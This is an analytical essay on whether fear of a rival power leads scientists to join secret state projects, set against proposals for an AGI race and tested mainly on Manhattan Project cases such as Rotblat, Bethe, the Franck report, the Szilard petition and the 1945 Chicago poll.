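# How fear of a rival power affects scientists' willingness to join secret state projects

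## The claim and how it can be tested

Governments that want a secret weapon need scientists to build it, and scientists can usually find other work. Recruiters have often responded by warning that an enemy will build the weapon first. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War, partly because they feared a German atomic bomb. The same reasoning has since been applied to computing. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

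The claim behind such appeals is that scientists who would otherwise refuse secret state work accept it when they believe that their society may lose a contest with an enemy and that losing would be disastrous. An engineer who would have taken the job anyway, for the salary or the equipment, is not evidence for the claim, even if that engineer also feared the enemy. The claim concerns what scientists believed when they decided, so it can be true even if the enemy was nowhere near success.

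### Rivalry, competition and war

*Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, by Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, defines rivalry as competition combined with the perception of threat from an enemy. By this definition, the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but France and Germany have not been since 1955, because they have competed for leadership in Europe without fearing each other's armies. Echevarria's *Strategic Rivalries* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which rivals put weakening one particular opponent ahead of their other interests and have little regard for bargaining.

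An existential rivalry is a contest in which people believe that the rival's success would end their country, their people or their way of life. It need not involve fighting. Of 139 rivalries since 1815 that Echevarria discusses, 76 ended peacefully, with both sides still able to compete. The distinction between rivalry and war matters for testing the claim because war gives scientists other reasons to join secret projects, such as having friends at the front or wanting the war to end. For example, a physicist who went to Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, in 1943 was responding to a war as well as a rivalry.

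Kucherenko (2023), in *Existential Threat as a Casus Belli*, calls the word "existential" meaningless when applied to states, a manipulative trope that pushes people to act without giving them good reasons. States can return after they disappear, and Kucherenko counts 30 that exist today out of 50 on one scholarly list of dead states. That is a fair reason to distrust the word when a recruiter uses it, but some recruits feared the murder of a people, which restoring a state cannot reverse. Leo Szilard, the physicist who did most to get American bomb research started, was afraid of what the Nazis intended for the Jews, as Forge recounts in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007).

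Because the definition depends on belief, two people can disagree about which kind of contest they are in with the same rival. The US National Security Strategy of 2025 identifies China as an economic competitor, according to the Army War College's *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced Washington, wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Hindsight doesn't settle such disagreements when the aim is to explain behaviour. Colaresi and colleagues concede that the Soviet Union may have been a weaker competitor than it seemed, but say that decision-makers' perceptions at the time are what matter.

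### Secret projects and the people inside them

A secret state project is research that a government directs or pays for while keeping its purpose or results from the public, and often from most of the people working on it. The Manhattan Project set the pattern for later American programmes, with hidden budgets, cover stories and minimal disclosure to Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014).

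Staff on such a project normally need a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret material, given after a background check. Clearance alone gives them little access, because managers tell each worker only what that worker's task requires, a practice called compartmentalisation. Most Manhattan Project workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted on weekly scientific meetings there, but that openness did not extend outside the laboratory.

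Fear of a German atomic bomb could not have motivated workers to join if they had never heard of such a weapon, which complicates any test of the claim. But managers told even workers who didn't know the project's purpose to keep silent because of the enemy. The project's official history, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, attributes secrecy largely to patriotism, loyalty to the soldiers and the wish to keep information from the enemy.

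The newest proposals concern AGI, which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Definitions differ on how capable it must be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare it with the most competent humans. A definition common in expert surveys, quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), requires only that it do most professions as well as a typical human. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition, and notes speculation from Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. Recruiters will have trouble using a race to AGI to persuade scientists who think it has already been built.

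### Approving, joining, staying and being compelled

A scientist gives up almost nothing by approving of a project, and plenty of people who think their country should have a weapon would rather somebody else designed it. Joining can mean giving up a post, and often a home and the freedom to publish. Staying is a separate decision, because by then the scientist has colleagues and unfinished experiments on the site, and leaving may look like disloyalty. It is therefore hard to tell from a poll of approval how many people would join, or from a full laboratory in a project's last year why its staff originally came.

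Willingness means readiness to do the work when refusal is possible, so a soldier's service under orders doesn't show whether he was willing. The US Army posted soldiers with scientific training to the Manhattan Project in its Special Engineer Detachment, which grew from 334 men in 1943 to more than 1,800 at Los Alamos alone by September 1945, according to Y-12, the federal nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One of them told Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history collection, that he had no idea where the Army was taking him.

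Soldiers assigned to the project can still provide evidence about effort. Some of them ran punched-card calculating machines for the physicist Richard Feynman, and the Army would not tell them what the numbers were for. *Scientists in uniform* describes how Feynman got permission, through Oppenheimer, to give them a lecture on the project. They saw that they were fighting a war, began inventing better methods and worked at night, which Feynman called a "complete transformation". Knowing the purpose made these men work harder, but the episode doesn't show whether it would have made them volunteer, because nobody had asked them to.

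### Other reasons for joining

Recruiters rarely make one appeal at a time. Richard Baker, a 25-year-old chemist, describes his own recruitment to Los Alamos in the Nuclear Museum's *Secrecy*. The recruiters told him that it was a vital defence project, that it was technically very challenging, and that they would have no trouble arranging his leave of absence. They did not tell him what he would be making. One short pitch thus appealed to duty, curiosity and career at once, and any test of the claim has to separate fear of a rival from motives like these:

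- Scientific interest. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, once he had concluded that Germany had no bomb. Curiosity about whether the calculations would come true was the reason he most often heard from colleagues who stayed, as Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account*.
- Pay and career, including the fear of what a refusal may cost later on.
- Colleagues. Feynman joined after another physicist, Bob Wilson, walked into his office at Princeton. Wilson shared the secret, Feynman recalls in *Feynman on Los Alamos*, because he was sure that anyone who knew it would have to go along. That could be the pull of the threat, or of the problem, or of Wilson.
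- Duty to a country at war, which would hold even if the enemy had no such weapon in hand.
- Belief that the thing can be built. This one is easy to confuse with fear, because the two can arrive in the same week. When Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, physicists elsewhere learned that a bomb might be possible and that German scientists knew as much.
- Not knowing the purpose, as with Baker.

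### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would come from following the same scientists before and after a threat appeared. If those who had turned down military work then took it up, and nothing else had changed, fear of the rival would be the natural explanation. But other things usually change too, because a new threat tends to bring new money and laboratories and sometimes, as with fission, the news that the weapon is feasible.

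The claim can also be tested when the threat disappears. If fear of a rival led scientists to join, some of them should leave once the rival is no longer a threat. Departures are fairly strong evidence for the claim, since people who leave give something up. Staying is weaker evidence against it, because scientists may stay out of habit or for their careers after the original motive has gone, or because a new enemy has replaced the old one.

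If some scientists refused to join a project despite fearing the same threat as those who joined, their refusals count against the claim by showing that fear is not always enough. A refusal by a physicist who thought the enemy harmless does not. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of each person's reasons, but secrecy can make such records misleading or incomplete. When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, its intelligence chief insisted that he tell nobody why. The official story became that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which hid the fact that he left because of the bomb's purpose. The box containing his letters and notes disappeared on the train to New York. For security, others at Los Alamos conducted much of their business by word of mouth and destroyed some papers.

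Much of the evidence therefore comes from memory. Rotblat wrote forty years after the events and Feynman published about thirty years after them, when everyone knew what had happened at Hiroshima and how little progress Germany had made toward a bomb. Fear of Hitler is also a more comfortable motive to remember than a good salary. Some details differ between accounts. Rotblat wrote that the intelligence chief "insisted" on silence, but in the version in The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened him with arrest.

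The people who speak are not a fair sample either. Feynman, who joined the Manhattan Project as a graduate student, says in *Los Alamos From Below* that many of those who talk about the place were from the "higher echelons" and worried about big decisions, while he worried about none. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how it was used. Such scientists have less reason to write memoirs about their conscience. Someone who turned down a vague approach in 1943 may never have learned what the offer was.

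Survey experiments avoid some of this. Researchers show randomly chosen groups different versions of a scenario, such as one with a rival close behind and one without, and compare the answers. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference between their answers comes from the wording. But people may not do what they say they would. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment using real-world behavioral data* gives theoretical grounds for expecting intentions to predict behaviour less well when the personal risk is high, as it presumably is for someone moving their family to a closed laboratory. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* shows a gap between intentions and behaviour in another field. Researchers tested the same reminders on real patients and, in online experiments with 3,181 people, on stated intentions. Online, adding a video slightly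 raised interest in vaccination, while wording that presented the dose as already the reader's own made no detectable difference. The pattern among real patients was different. Answers about joining a weapons programme can mislead researchers in the same way.

Surveys also have trouble telling cause from effect. *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression* reports that its design can't show whether people back a kind of aid because of the consequences they expect, or expect good consequences because they already back it. Similarly, scientists may come to believe that the rival is ahead because they already want the job.

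### The race argument and its four premises

"If we do not build it, they will" is a compressed argument. Written out from the point of view of the person whom the recruiter is trying to persuade, it has four premises:

1. The rival is trying to build it.
2. The rival can succeed.
3. My work changes who is first.
4. My government can be trusted with the result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a similar reconstruction of the case for governments to race to AGI. In their account, it assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone gains a decisive advantage, that the nation's security depends on who that is, and that somebody else is racing or likely to. These premises are enough for a government, but a scientist also has to believe that their own work would make a difference, which is the premise recruiters can least easily prove.

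A rough calculation shows why the stakes have to be so high. Let r be the chance that the rival is trying, s the chance that a rival who tries can succeed, d the amount by which one recruit raises the home side's chance of being first against such a rival, and G how much better the world goes if the home government gets there first. The expected benefit of joining is then r × s × d × G. Take r as 0.9, s as 0.5 and d as 0.001, which is generous for one scientist in a project of thousands. The chance that this recruit decides the outcome is about 1 in 2,200. At those odds, few people would give up a career they liked to win a trade dispute, but some might do so to prevent the end of their society. If any of the four numbers is zero, the expected benefit is also zero and this argument for joining fails.

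For AI, the premise that the rival is trying is disputed. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and that the real race is mostly among American companies. Scientists who join may also help make the premise true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They object that the other side's choice is not fixed, since a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too.

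The premise about one's own contribution conflicts with a familiar argument for joining, that somebody else will take the job anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, whose family will be poor if he declines a post making weapons of mass destruction, and whose replacement would do more harm in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains that Williams used the case to criticize a way of reasoning that leaves no room for George's own convictions about what his life is for, not to prove that George should refuse. The case also raises a practical problem for recruiters. If an equally good replacement is waiting, George's joining does nothing to beat the rival, so "we need you" and "someone else will do it" can't both be strong reasons.

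Recruits have to trust their government's ability to control what it builds as well as its intentions. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) objects that racing assumes the state that builds AGI will be able to control it, and argues that it probably won't. If so, G could be negative, and a recruit who sped up the work would do harm even if their side won. The trust also has to hold over time because, as Forge points out, weapons research produces designs that outlast the emergency that justified them and pass to people the designer never chose to help. Forge proposes that scientists do such research only under an immediate threat of aggression, keep the patents, and license the work to the state until the danger passes, after which any leftover weapons would be destroyed. He allows that this may be utopian.

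## The Manhattan Project: joining, refusing and staying

Scientists were the first to appeal to the fear that a rival would build an atomic bomb, and they made that appeal to governments. Leo Szilard had applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone knew which element could sustain one. He was in New York when fission was discovered, and he thought Washington needed to know urgently, but he doubted that officials would listen to him. So he wrote a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein, an old friend, to sign it. As Houghton (2013) recounts in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, the letter of 2 August 1939 described a bomb that a boat could carry into a harbour and that might destroy the whole port. It ended by warning that the Germans had already begun research.

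Roosevelt appointed a committee, and the government made a first grant of $6,000 for uranium oxide. By November 1941 it had spent only about $300,000 on fission. Two historians of the programme, whom Houghton quotes, attribute the delay partly to the United States still being at peace, and say that too many scientists "found it unpleasant to turn their thoughts to weapons of mass destruction". For two years, fear of a German bomb drove a few refugees to act, but not most of their American colleagues.

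In Britain, two more refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote a memorandum in 1940 concluding that an atomic bomb could probably be built. In 1941 a government committee estimated the money and material needed and recommended working with the Americans. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, describes Szilard, Einstein, Frisch and Peierls as extremely worried about a Nazi bomb, and thinks it mattered a good deal that all four were Europeans of Jewish descent.

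### The mistaken belief in a German lead

By 1942, American scientists agreed that Germany was ahead, with guesses at its lead ranging from six months to two or even three years. They were wrong, but Houghton argues that their fear was reasonable given what they knew.

In June 1939 the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published an article on whether the energy in the nucleus could be put to use, and in August he wrote a popular version for a newspaper. Peter Debye, who had directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin until he was forced out, reached the United States in January 1940. He didn't know what the institute was working on, but he had noticed that practically everyone in Germany who understood atomic physics or isotope separation was going in and out of it. In June 1942 Szilard passed on a third-hand report from Switzerland that the Germans already had a chain reaction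 going. The Americans did not have one until that December. Germany also had the industry for a large project, and its conquests had given it access to cyclotrons, the particle accelerators that German physicists had lacked, in laboratories in Copenhagen and Paris.

Arthur Compton ran the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which worked on reactors and plutonium. He wrote that summer that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as clever as his own colleagues and had started earlier. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but points out that it was also convenient, since Compton was using it to argue for speeding up his own programme.

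In June 1942, the German uranium committee decided that separating isotopes was too hard to attempt in wartime and turned to reactors for powering ships. Werner Heisenberg, who led the work, later estimated that German nuclear research cost about 5 million marks in total, compared with perhaps 200 or 300 million for rockets.

American fear of a German bomb peaked just as the Germans gave up on building one. Wellerstein explains that as the Americans became convinced they could build a bomb soon, they became more worried that the Germans were already building one. Any evidence that a bomb would work was also evidence that Germany could build it. This makes it hard to tell whether fear of Germany or confidence in the physics came first for anyone who joined in 1942.

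### Rotblat, Teller and Bethe

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came to Liverpool in April 1939 to work under James Chadwick. The idea of a bomb had occurred to him early that year, and he tried to put it out of his mind because he didn't think scientists should make weapons. But he kept thinking about German physicists who might have fewer scruples. Over several months he worked out a justification, which was that if Hitler had a bomb, the only way to stop him using it would be to have one too and threaten to retaliate.

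Even then he wasn't sure he should do the work himself. In *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, a 1989 conversation published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he describes taking his calculations to Poland in August 1939 and asking his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, what to do. Wertenstein found nothing wrong with the physics. He refused to give advice but said he would not work on such a thing himself. Rotblat got back to Liverpool two days before the war began. Germany overran Poland within weeks. Rotblat could no longer see what would stop the German army, so he went to Chadwick and proposed starting work on a bomb.

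This is close to the before-and-after comparison that would best test the claim. Between August and October, Rotblat's calculations and his dislike of weapons work did not change, and nobody offered him money or a better post. But Germany conquered his country in those months and his wife was trapped there, so his fear of a German bomb was mixed with other concerns.

Rotblat's reasoning also differed from the usual race appeal. A counter-threat doesn't have to be ready first, so he only needed to believe that Britain could avoid being left without a bomb. His argument for building one would no longer apply if Germany had no bomb, because there would be nothing to deter. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* (1998), he says that he wanted to build the bomb in order that it should not be used.

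In the spring of 1940, as the German army invaded Belgium and the Netherlands, Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist teaching in Washington, heard President Roosevelt address an inter-American conference. Teller did not normally go to hear politicians, but he went because of the invasion. In a filmed interview for the Web of Stories archive, he recalled Roosevelt saying that the danger would hardly exist without the new weapons of science, but that if scientists didn't work on weapons, the Nazis would conquer the world. Teller knew about Einstein's letter and thought he might be the only person in an audience of a couple of thousand who did. He had a strange feeling that Roosevelt was talking to him.

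Teller was quoting the speech from memory many years later. If he had it roughly right, Roosevelt appealed to the survival of the whole world and didn't mention a German atomic bomb. Teller made that connection himself. He says he wasn't happy about leaving pure physics, which he found wonderful, so he is at least the kind of scientist the claim is about. But he calls the speech only "a part of my motivation", and the problem itself clearly fascinated him. While driving to California in 1942 to help design the fission bomb, he was already saying that it was more or less a sure thing and that they should be thinking about a hydrogen bomb.

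His companion on that drive was Hans Bethe, whose case is the most useful of the three because he initially refused to join. Bethe had lost his post at Tübingen under the Nazis' racial laws and was teaching at Cornell. After France fell in 1940, he looked for military work on his own, since as an enemy alien he was unlikely to be invited. He studied how shells penetrate armour. Then he and Teller asked the aerodynamics expert Theodore von Kármán for a problem and wrote a paper on shock waves. The government classified it at once, and neither of them was allowed to see it again. After Pearl Harbor, by then an American citizen, Bethe joined the secret radar project at MIT.

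Bethe feared Nazi Germany enough to seek out secret work, but for months he refused to work on the bomb. According to *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005), he thought it a boondoggle because he believed nobody could collect enough weapons-grade uranium in time to affect the war. PBS's *Scientists and Mathematicians in America* quotes him as saying that a bomb seemed "so remote that I completely refused to have anything to do with it". He changed his mind in the summer of 1942, after seeing Enrico Fermi's progress towards a self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago. A working reactor would make plutonium, which could be used in a bomb instead of the scarce uranium. The following year Bethe became head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

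Bethe had as much reason to fear Hitler in 1940 as in 1942, but his estimate of whether the bomb would work had changed. Fear of the enemy had been enough to bring him into military research, but not into the bomb project. A warning about German progress would probably not have persuaded him to join while he thought the bomb couldn't be built in time, because he would have had little reason to fear that Germany would build it.

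According to PBS, Bethe had already accepted an invitation to a summer of design work at Berkeley before he saw Fermi's experiment, because he was desperate to contribute something to the war. He may therefore have been willing to spend a summer on a bomb that he still doubted would work, although he did not move to Los Alamos until he believed it would.

### What recruiters said

Secrecy made it hard for recruiters to appeal to the race with Germany. Warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb would reveal that such a bomb was possible, so recruiters often made other appeals. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist at the Met Lab, didn't mention an enemy. He told people that the work was "more important than the discovery of electricity" and that he would explain once they had arrived. "This almost always brought them," he recalled, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*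 on why people joined. Bethe, who didn't mention an enemy either, invited the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam by letter in 1943 to join an unidentified project doing important work, with physics that had something to do with the interior of stars.

Others joined because of the people or because the work sounded interesting. Robert Christy found reactor research in Chicago more interesting than teaching twelve hours a week at the Illinois Institute of Technology. He was delighted when his old teacher Oppenheimer asked him to come to Los Alamos, because he would more or less have followed him "to the ends of the earth". Katharine Way, a nuclear physicist in Tennessee, heard rumours of a big project in Chicago, phoned her former supervisor John Wheeler and talked her way in.

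Some of those who knew the project's purpose do describe fear. Leona Marshall Libby, a physicist at Chicago and later at the Hanford plutonium works, remembered everyone being terrified that the Germans were ahead. She said the project's leaders had been to school with the German physicists and passed their terror on. John Shacter, an Austrian refugee and engineer at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, recalled working day and night because he thought whoever got the bomb first would win the war. But both are describing the mood of people already on the project, so their memories are good evidence that fear made scientists work harder and weaker evidence that it made them join.

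By some estimates, more than 600,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, and the vast majority did not know what it was for. Bill Wilcox asked at his Oak Ridge job interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret. James Forde, who washed test tubes in a laboratory at Columbia University, found out from a newspaper headline after Hiroshima. Many people came for the wages. Kattie Strickland, a Black janitor at Oak Ridge, was not allowed to live with her husband, who also worked there, but she earned more money than she had ever seen. Dorothy Wilkinson joined straight from high school because her brother had died on the battleship *Arizona* at Pearl Harbor, so she presumably had Japan in mind.

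Within the Manhattan Project, then, the claim can be true only of the minority who had been told about the bomb or had guessed. Even for that minority, the museum's interviews can't show how common each motive was, because the interviewees weren't a representative sample.

### People who refused

A few leading physicists refused to work on the wartime bomb. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names Max Born and Lise Meitner. Meitner had worked in Berlin with Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, until she had to flee Germany. She understood the physics as well as anyone and had at least as much reason to fear a Nazi victory as the refugees who joined.

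Wertenstein's answer to Rotblat is also relevant, although nobody had offered him a job. He was a Polish physicist speaking weeks before the invasion, in more danger than anyone in Liverpool or New York. He had just checked the calculations and found them plausible, but he still said he would not do it. He didn't survive the war. Cases like these show that some scientists could believe in both the threat and the weapon and still refuse, but they can't show how many did.

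Rotblat almost missed the American project. Under the agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill, scientists sent from Britain had to be British subjects, and officials began processing naturalisation papers for him that he hadn't asked for. He still feared a German bomb, but he wasn't prepared to give up his nationality to work against it. Many of his former colleagues in Poland had been murdered, and he meant to go home after the war and help rebuild science there, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. His team left for America without him in 1943. About two weeks later, General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, agreed to make an exception for him.

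### When the German threat disappeared

The danger that had brought people like Rotblat to the project went away in 1944 and 1945. Whether this tests the claim depends on who knew the danger had gone, and when they knew.

By the end of 1943 the British had concluded, before the Americans did, that the German programme was making no real progress towards a bomb, because they could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. They had better networks in Europe than the Americans, and a source inside Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a scientific publisher. When they told the Americans, Groves replied early in 1944 that he agreed German use of an atomic weapon was unlikely, but that he couldn't rule it out while reports kept arriving that the enemy had enough raw material. Wellerstein sees this as caution about evidence that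 was still mostly negative.

New scares were still reaching Los Alamos. On one visit in 1944, Chadwick told Rotblat about strange German constructions on the coasts of Normandy and Belgium. Intelligence officers suspected the Germans might be planning to fire radioactive material at London from there. Rotblat calculated that they couldn't make enough of it to do real harm.

Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear research. Clues led its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, to the university at Strasbourg, where the Nazis had installed several leading scientists. The team arrived with the army in November 1944. The scientists it detained wouldn't talk, but they had left behind many papers, according to HistoryNet. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely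 to have one in any reasonable time. By the spring of 1945, Alsos had captured enough sites and people to be certain.

Groves was convinced by the beginning of December 1944 that the Germans had achieved little, according to his biographer Stan Norris, who discusses the dates in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit how far the news spread among the scientists so that they would keep working. Most people on the project did not learn it until after the war.

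This weakens the test considerably, because a physicist who stayed at Los Alamos through the winter of 1944 may have stayed because he was still afraid. If Norris is right, though, Groves thought that good news about Germany might lead staff to leave, and he knew his staff better than most. That is indirect evidence that fear of Germany helped keep people there.

After Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, nobody could think that it was about to finish a bomb. Japan did not replace it as a nuclear rival. American intelligence had dismissed the possibility of a Japanese bomb because the country lacked the raw materials, the industry and enough trained physicists, and Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, says that Japan's lack of resources was common knowledge in the laboratory. In March, Groves had recorded a conversation in which he and the undersecretary of war agreed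 that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead.

### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat had begun to doubt the danger of a German bomb almost as soon as he reached Los Alamos in January 1944. The Americans were committing huge amounts of money and people, their industry was untouched by bombing, and they were still a long way from a weapon. He didn't believe that Germany could match that effort in the middle of a war it was losing. He stayed because he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut.

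That March, Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living. By Rotblat's account, Groves said the real purpose of making the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting the Germans, and he felt he was being asked to betray an ally. Around the same time he was talking to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came to his room in the mornings to listen to the BBC news. Bohr expected a nuclear arms race between East and West after the war, which Rotblat had never considered.

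In October, Chadwick told Rotblat that, according to intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat decided to leave. Chadwick disagreed but passed on his request, then told him that security officers had a thick file on him. They believed he was a spy who planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. Rotblat could show that the dates and places recorded in their evidence were wrong, and the case collapsed. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

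By his own account, Rotblat joined because he feared a German bomb and left when he learned that there wasn't one. No other case from the project fits the claim as well. But the case rests on his 1985 essay and later interviews, and parts of his account are open to doubt.

In his essay, Rotblat writes that Groves said at a dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he warns that these may not have been Groves's exact words. When Rotblat told the story again in 1989, subduing the Russians was one purpose among others, which would be a much less surprising thing for a general to say. Norris dates the dinner to late March and points out that Rotblat stayed for another eight months. He thinks the news about Germany explains Rotblat's departure better than the remark does.

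Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, raises a bigger problem by arguing, as Wellerstein reports, that Rotblat was partly pushed out. At the end of 1944 Groves was in a dispute with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Removing everyone who wasn't British from his delegation would have simplified matters for Chadwick, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. Chadwick also wanted him in Liverpool for his experience with cyclotrons. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble".

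Rotblat noted at the time that he had left out personal matters, and that this didn't make them unimportant. One was his worry about his wife, Tola, which was real even though it was also the cover story for his departure. He learned in March 1945 that the Nazis had murdered her at Belzec.

None of this suggests that Rotblat would have asked to leave while he still feared a German bomb, but it does suggest that leaving was easier for him than it might have been, since his superior had reasons to want him elsewhere and a good job was waiting. He didn't give up nuclear physics at once, and for some years he taught it to people he knew would work on the British atomic programme. Forty years later, he still thought that the same fear might lead him to do such work again. He ends his essay by admitting that, not being an absolute pacifist, he couldn't guarantee that he would behave differently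 if a similar situation arose.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat asked himself why so many colleagues who had also joined because of Germany didn't leave. The most common reason was curiosity, and those who gave it thought that the time to debate the bomb's use would come after the test. Others accepted the argument that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives, and planned to oppose any further use of the bomb once peace had come. In his 1998 interview, Rotblat adds that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners changed many people's minds about using it. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but were afraid that saying so would damage their careers. Rotblat thought that all of these scientists had a social conscience, but that they were a minority and their colleagues mostly left such decisions to others.

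His list may not be fully reliable. He couldn't discuss the matter once he had asked to leave, so he drew the reasons from earlier conversations and from "much later ones". Some of these people were therefore explaining themselves after Hiroshima to a colleague who had left the project, and this may have made them more likely to give a respectable-sounding reason, such as saving lives, than to admit that they had never thought about it.

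When the BBC asked Richard Feynman shortly before his death how he felt about taking part, he admitted that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined. If he was typical, many scientists decided to join in 1942 or 1943 and were then too busy to decide whether to stay, so searching for their reasons for staying may be slightly misguided. Libby, who did think about it afterwards, had no regrets. She said that in a war to the death, people don't stand around and ask whether it is right.

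The project's purpose also changed, from deterring a German bomb to attacking Japan, which had no bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes Wellerstein's view that scientists like Szilard, who pushed for the bomb early and opposed it later, didn't really change their minds, because the project's goals had changed. The shift was gradual, so physicists never had to choose on a particular day between resigning and accepting the new purpose.

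The number of scientists who stayed after Germany surrendered in May 1945 counts against the strongest form of the claim, that only fear of a German bomb kept them on the project. But the war with Japan continued, and a physicist with friends in the Pacific had a reason to carry on that had nothing to do with a rival's bomb. No one can say how many would have stayed if the whole war had ended in May.

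### Dissent in Chicago

While scientists at Los Alamos were racing to assemble the bombs, those at the Met Lab in Chicago had largely solved their main problems and had time to think about what would happen next. Younger scientists organised discussions, despite Army orders that they meet only in twos and threes. Senior scientists, including Szilard, had already been worrying about the same questions.

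In June 1945 a committee of seven, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, advised the government in a report not to use the bomb on Japan, as Kutchesfahani (2020) describes in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*. Its members included Szilard and Seaborg, who had brought so many people to the laboratory. They wanted the United States to reveal the bomb with a demonstration somewhere uninhabited. They argued that an unannounced attack would "precipitate the race of armaments" and make an international agreement to control such weapons harder to reach. Germany had been beaten, and the committee now used the danger of a race with the next rival as a reason for restraint.

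The report went to the Interim Committee, which the secretary of war had set up to advise on nuclear energy. Compton sent it on with a covering memo that Byers thinks he wrote to weaken its effect. Four days later a panel of four scientists (Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) advised that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

Szilard then tried petitioning the president. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), signed by him and 69 others at the Met Lab, is dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test. The signers wrote that until recently they had to fear an atomic attack on the United States, and that the only defence might have been a counterattack "by the same means". With Germany defeated, they wrote, "this danger is averted".

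The petition is better evidence than anything in the later memoirs, because it dates from before Hiroshima and 70 people signed it. The signers describe the same fear that Rotblat remembered, including his idea of answering one bomb with another, and they say that the fear is over. However, it helped their case to describe the bomb as a defensive project that had outlived its purpose, and the signatures don't prove that every signer had joined for the reason the petition gives. One signer, Katharine Way, had talked her way into the laboratory after hearing a rumour.

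The signers asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities first. They neither asked him to stop the project nor threatened to leave it. Signing still carried some risk. Officials later drew up lists that sorted Szilard's co-signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with these details, thinks it reasonable to conclude that the lists were meant for retaliation.

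Also in July, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, a director at the Met Lab, to find out what the scientists as a whole thought. Daniels gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups one at a time, and each person put the number of a preferred option in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
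|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most effective for a prompt surrender with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
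| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

About two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled took part. Daniels did not include the Argonne Laboratory or the patent division.

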